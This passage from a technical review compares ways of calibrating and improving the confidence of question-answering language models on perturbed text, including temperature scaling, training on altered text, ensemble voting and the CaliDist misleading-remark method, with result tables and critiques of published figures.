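A better-calibrated score does not necessarily separate wrong answers from right ones. When there are two options, temperature scaling keeps all the answers in the same order of confidence. A threshold of 0.8 after scaling with T = 2.38 accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.964 before scaling, so an operator could have removed the same confident errors, and lost the same right answers, by raising the threshold. With more options the order can change a little, but scaling adds no information about which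 answers are wrong. It does bring a confidence of 0.8 closer to meaning an 80% chance of being right, which the rule for choosing a threshold assumes.

A single temperature may also suit some tasks badly. On the original questions, Gemma-3-27B had a calibration error of 5 to 7 points in reading comprehension and 38 to 44 points in rating product reviews. A temperature fitted to both tasks together is probably too high for reading comprehension. Yu and colleagues found that the benefit varied between tasks. They also found that fitting a separate temperature for each task reversed most of the cases where a shared temperature had made the probabilities worse.

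Using both correction and scaling gave a better Brier score than either alone for all six models, because they act on different things. On the heavier changes, correction improved the Brier score more than scaling did for Qwen3-8B, while scaling improved it more for Gemma-3-27B.

### Training on altered text

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, training on perturbed text removed most of the extra errors caused by character noise but almost none of those caused by word substitution. This training also failed against the single-letter attacks on film reviews, where Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models still made errors when the attacks changed words that had not been attacked in training.

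Training works better on homoglyphs than on typos, probably because homoglyph noise is more regular. The list of homoglyphs is short, so the same few replacements appear thousands of times in training. Typos vary much more, and the attacker in the review test also picked the worst one. A simple lookup table might have removed the homoglyphs without any training.

Retraining may also mean that low confidence no longer signals a likely error, as seems to have happened with BERT under character noise. An operator who retrains a model should therefore choose the confidence threshold again, using altered passages that weren't in the training data.

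### Combining several models

Wu and colleagues also combined three copies of each model, one trained on clean text, one on half-perturbed text and one on fully perturbed text. The combined answer keeps every word that appears in at least two of the three answers. In the example about Western control of eastern territories, the three copies gave different answers under word substitution, but the combined answer was "Orientalism", which was correct.

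The table gives the number of errors. The "best copy" is whichever of the three made the fewest.

| Model and dataset | Perturbation | Clean-trained copy | Best copy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TriviaQA | Character noise | 7,608 | 5,880 | 3,935 |
| | Word substitution | 6,575 | 6,575 | 4,982 |
| | Paraphrase | 6,120 | 5,924 | 5,080 |
| BERT, SQuAD | Character noise | 4,028 | 1,856 | 2,509 |
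| | Word substitution | 2,981 | 2,858 | 3,329 |
| | Paraphrase | 1,766 | 1,766 | 2,500 |
| BiDAF with ELMo, SQuAD | Character noise | 7,879 | 3,115 | 3,698 |
| | Word substitution | 5,039 | 4,832 | 4,716 |
| | Paraphrase | 3,737 | 3,656 | 3,839 |

On TriviaQA, voting removed far more errors than training did, and it was the only remedy in the study that clearly helped against word substitution. With BERT on SQuAD, voting did worse than the copy trained on half-perturbed text, which made 1,931 errors under character noise. Wu and colleagues point out that TriviaQA started with a higher error rate, but this doesn't explain why voting did harm on SQuAD.

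The voting method may partly explain the vote's 2,500 errors on paraphrased SQuAD text. The three BERT copies made 1,766, 1,951 and 1,966 errors there, so at least two of them could be wrong together on at most 2,841 questions, and only if all three never failed on the same one. Copies of one model usually fail on many of the same questions, so 2,500 is suspiciously close to that limit. Combining answers word by word probably spoiled some that a vote on whole answers would have kept. On TriviaQA, combining them this way may have helped by removing surplus words from answers that were too long.

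These counts include all errors, not just confident ones. Kamath and colleagues provide some evidence on confidence, but they tested unfamiliar questions instead of perturbed text. They ran one BERT model 30 times per question, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time (dropout), and averaged the probability of the answer. The system could then answer 57.5% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% using a single ordinary run. Using only the disagreement among the 30 runs was much worse, at 24.5%. Averaging evidently improved the ranking of answers by confidence, but made the system 30 times slower.

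### Asking again and watching the answer

A system can also use perturbations to test an answer, lowering its confidence in that answer if a small change to the prompt moves the model to another one. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) does this with misleading remarks. The system records the model's answer and confidence for the original prompt, then asks again once for each of the other options, adding a remark such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by that option. Other versions ask whether the answer could be that option, or put a misleading sentence into the text itself.

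The method computes two numbers from the k repeated prompts:

μ = (sum of the confidences of all answers that changed) / k

δ = |original confidence − average confidence over the k prompts|

A high μ means the model changed its answer often and confidently, and a high δ means its confidence changed a lot. The system combines them into a reliability score, (1 − μ)/δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. It rescales this score to a range of 0 to 10 and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, using settings fitted on about 200 questions. It then multiplies the original confidence by this factor, which can only lower it.

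In this invented example, a question has four options and the model first answers "gravity" with a confidence of 0.95.

| Response to three misleading remarks | μ | δ | (1 − μ)/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "gravity", average confidence 0.93 | 0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| "Gravity" at 0.90 and 0.70, "condensation" at 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| A different answer every time, average confidence 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.001 | 51 |

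The first two rows are as they should be. The last row shows a weakness, because a model that gives in to every remark gets the best score as long as its confidence hardly changes. Jawad and Caragea intended μ to prevent this, but dividing by a very small δ can outweigh its effect. The problem may be rare in practice, though it could affect a model that is almost certain of everything.

The published results are still good. Over seven datasets and six models, the average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. The method also improved the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling can hardly do. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, and by 0.04 to 0.10 on three other datasets. In a test on legal contracts, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 29.8 points with stated confidence to 4.6 after adjustment.

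Some of the comparisons overstate the method's advantage. For Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling reduced the average error only from 26.3 to 24.1 points, while the version that uses assertions had an error of 3.8. A high enough temperature should bring an overconfident model's average confidence down to its accuracy, so the temperature may have been poorly fitted. The method also had a lower error than SPUQ, an earlier technique that rewords the prompt and measures agreement (4.7 against 12.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA). But SPUQ's figures on a second dataset are identical for two models, which looks like a copying mistake.

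The gains nearly disappeared when the method could use only a commercial model's stated confidence. GPT-4o mini's average error was 11.9 points without the method and between 10.9 and 12.2 with it, depending on the type of remark. Most of the tests used a fixed list of options, and the open models all had about eight billion parameters or fewer. The main tests started from ordinary text, so they don't show how well the method would work on a passage that already contains typos or swapped words.

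### When every version gives the same wrong answer

Stable answers are more likely to be right, but some are still wrong. Jawad and Caragea report that accuracy was often above 80% to 90% among answers that misleading remarks rarely changed. At 85% accuracy, 150 of every 1,000 stable answers would be wrong, and the method would leave many of them with high confidence.

Rewording a question and comparing the answers works best when the error depends on the wording. In the Doctor Who example from Gan and Ng, one phrasing produced 2009 and another 1963, so a system that tried both would detect a problem. The method doesn't help when the model ignores a crucial part of the question. Welbl and colleagues found that BERT kept the same answer after a change of name had made the question unanswerable, and a harmless rewording would probably have left that answer in place too. The system would then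 count agreement across rewordings as evidence for an answer that ignored part of the question.

Rephrasing the question also doesn't help when the passage itself has changed. If word substitution has swapped "eastern" and "northern" in the passage about the forts, a model that reads well will answer 1632 however the user phrases the question. Comparing the answer with another source might reveal the error. Repeated questioning is therefore more useful for models whose answers change easily with phrasing than for the stable, confident errors that a plausible substitution can cause.

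### Setting a threshold for altered text

The error predictor that Kamath and colleagues trained for unfamiliar questions is much simpler than BERT. It has only seven inputs: the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities.

| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on some unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
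| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and some unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The unfamiliar questions used in training helped even though they came from a different dataset than those in the test. They helped more when used to train the error predictor than when used to train BERT itself. For perturbed text, this suggests reserving some altered passages to train the error predictor, even if users' text will contain other kinds of damage. However, Kamath and colleagues didn't test perturbations, and the last row shows how far even the best predictor was from a perfect ranking.

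The error predictor built by Wu and colleagues did not include the model's probabilities and was of little use for BERT. Adding the highest few probabilities would be an easy improvement to test. It could also help detect ties between answers, which entropy-based confidence hides, because two probabilities of 0.5 are easy to distinguish from one of 0.9.

The percentages in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the largest share of questions a system could answer at a given accuracy if the threshold were chosen using the test results. In practice, an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, usually on clean text, and may get lower accuracy than intended.

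Later studies differ on how well such choices carry over. In the French study, settings chosen on clean questions still worked on questions with light typos. Jawad and Caragea found that settings fitted on easier tasks also reduced calibration error on harder ones. But when Terven and colleagues applied a filter fitted on TriviaQA to NQ-Open, it scored worse than refusing every question. It is safest to check the threshold on altered questions with known answers, separately for misspellings, swapped words and paraphrases, since an average over all three could hide a failure on one.
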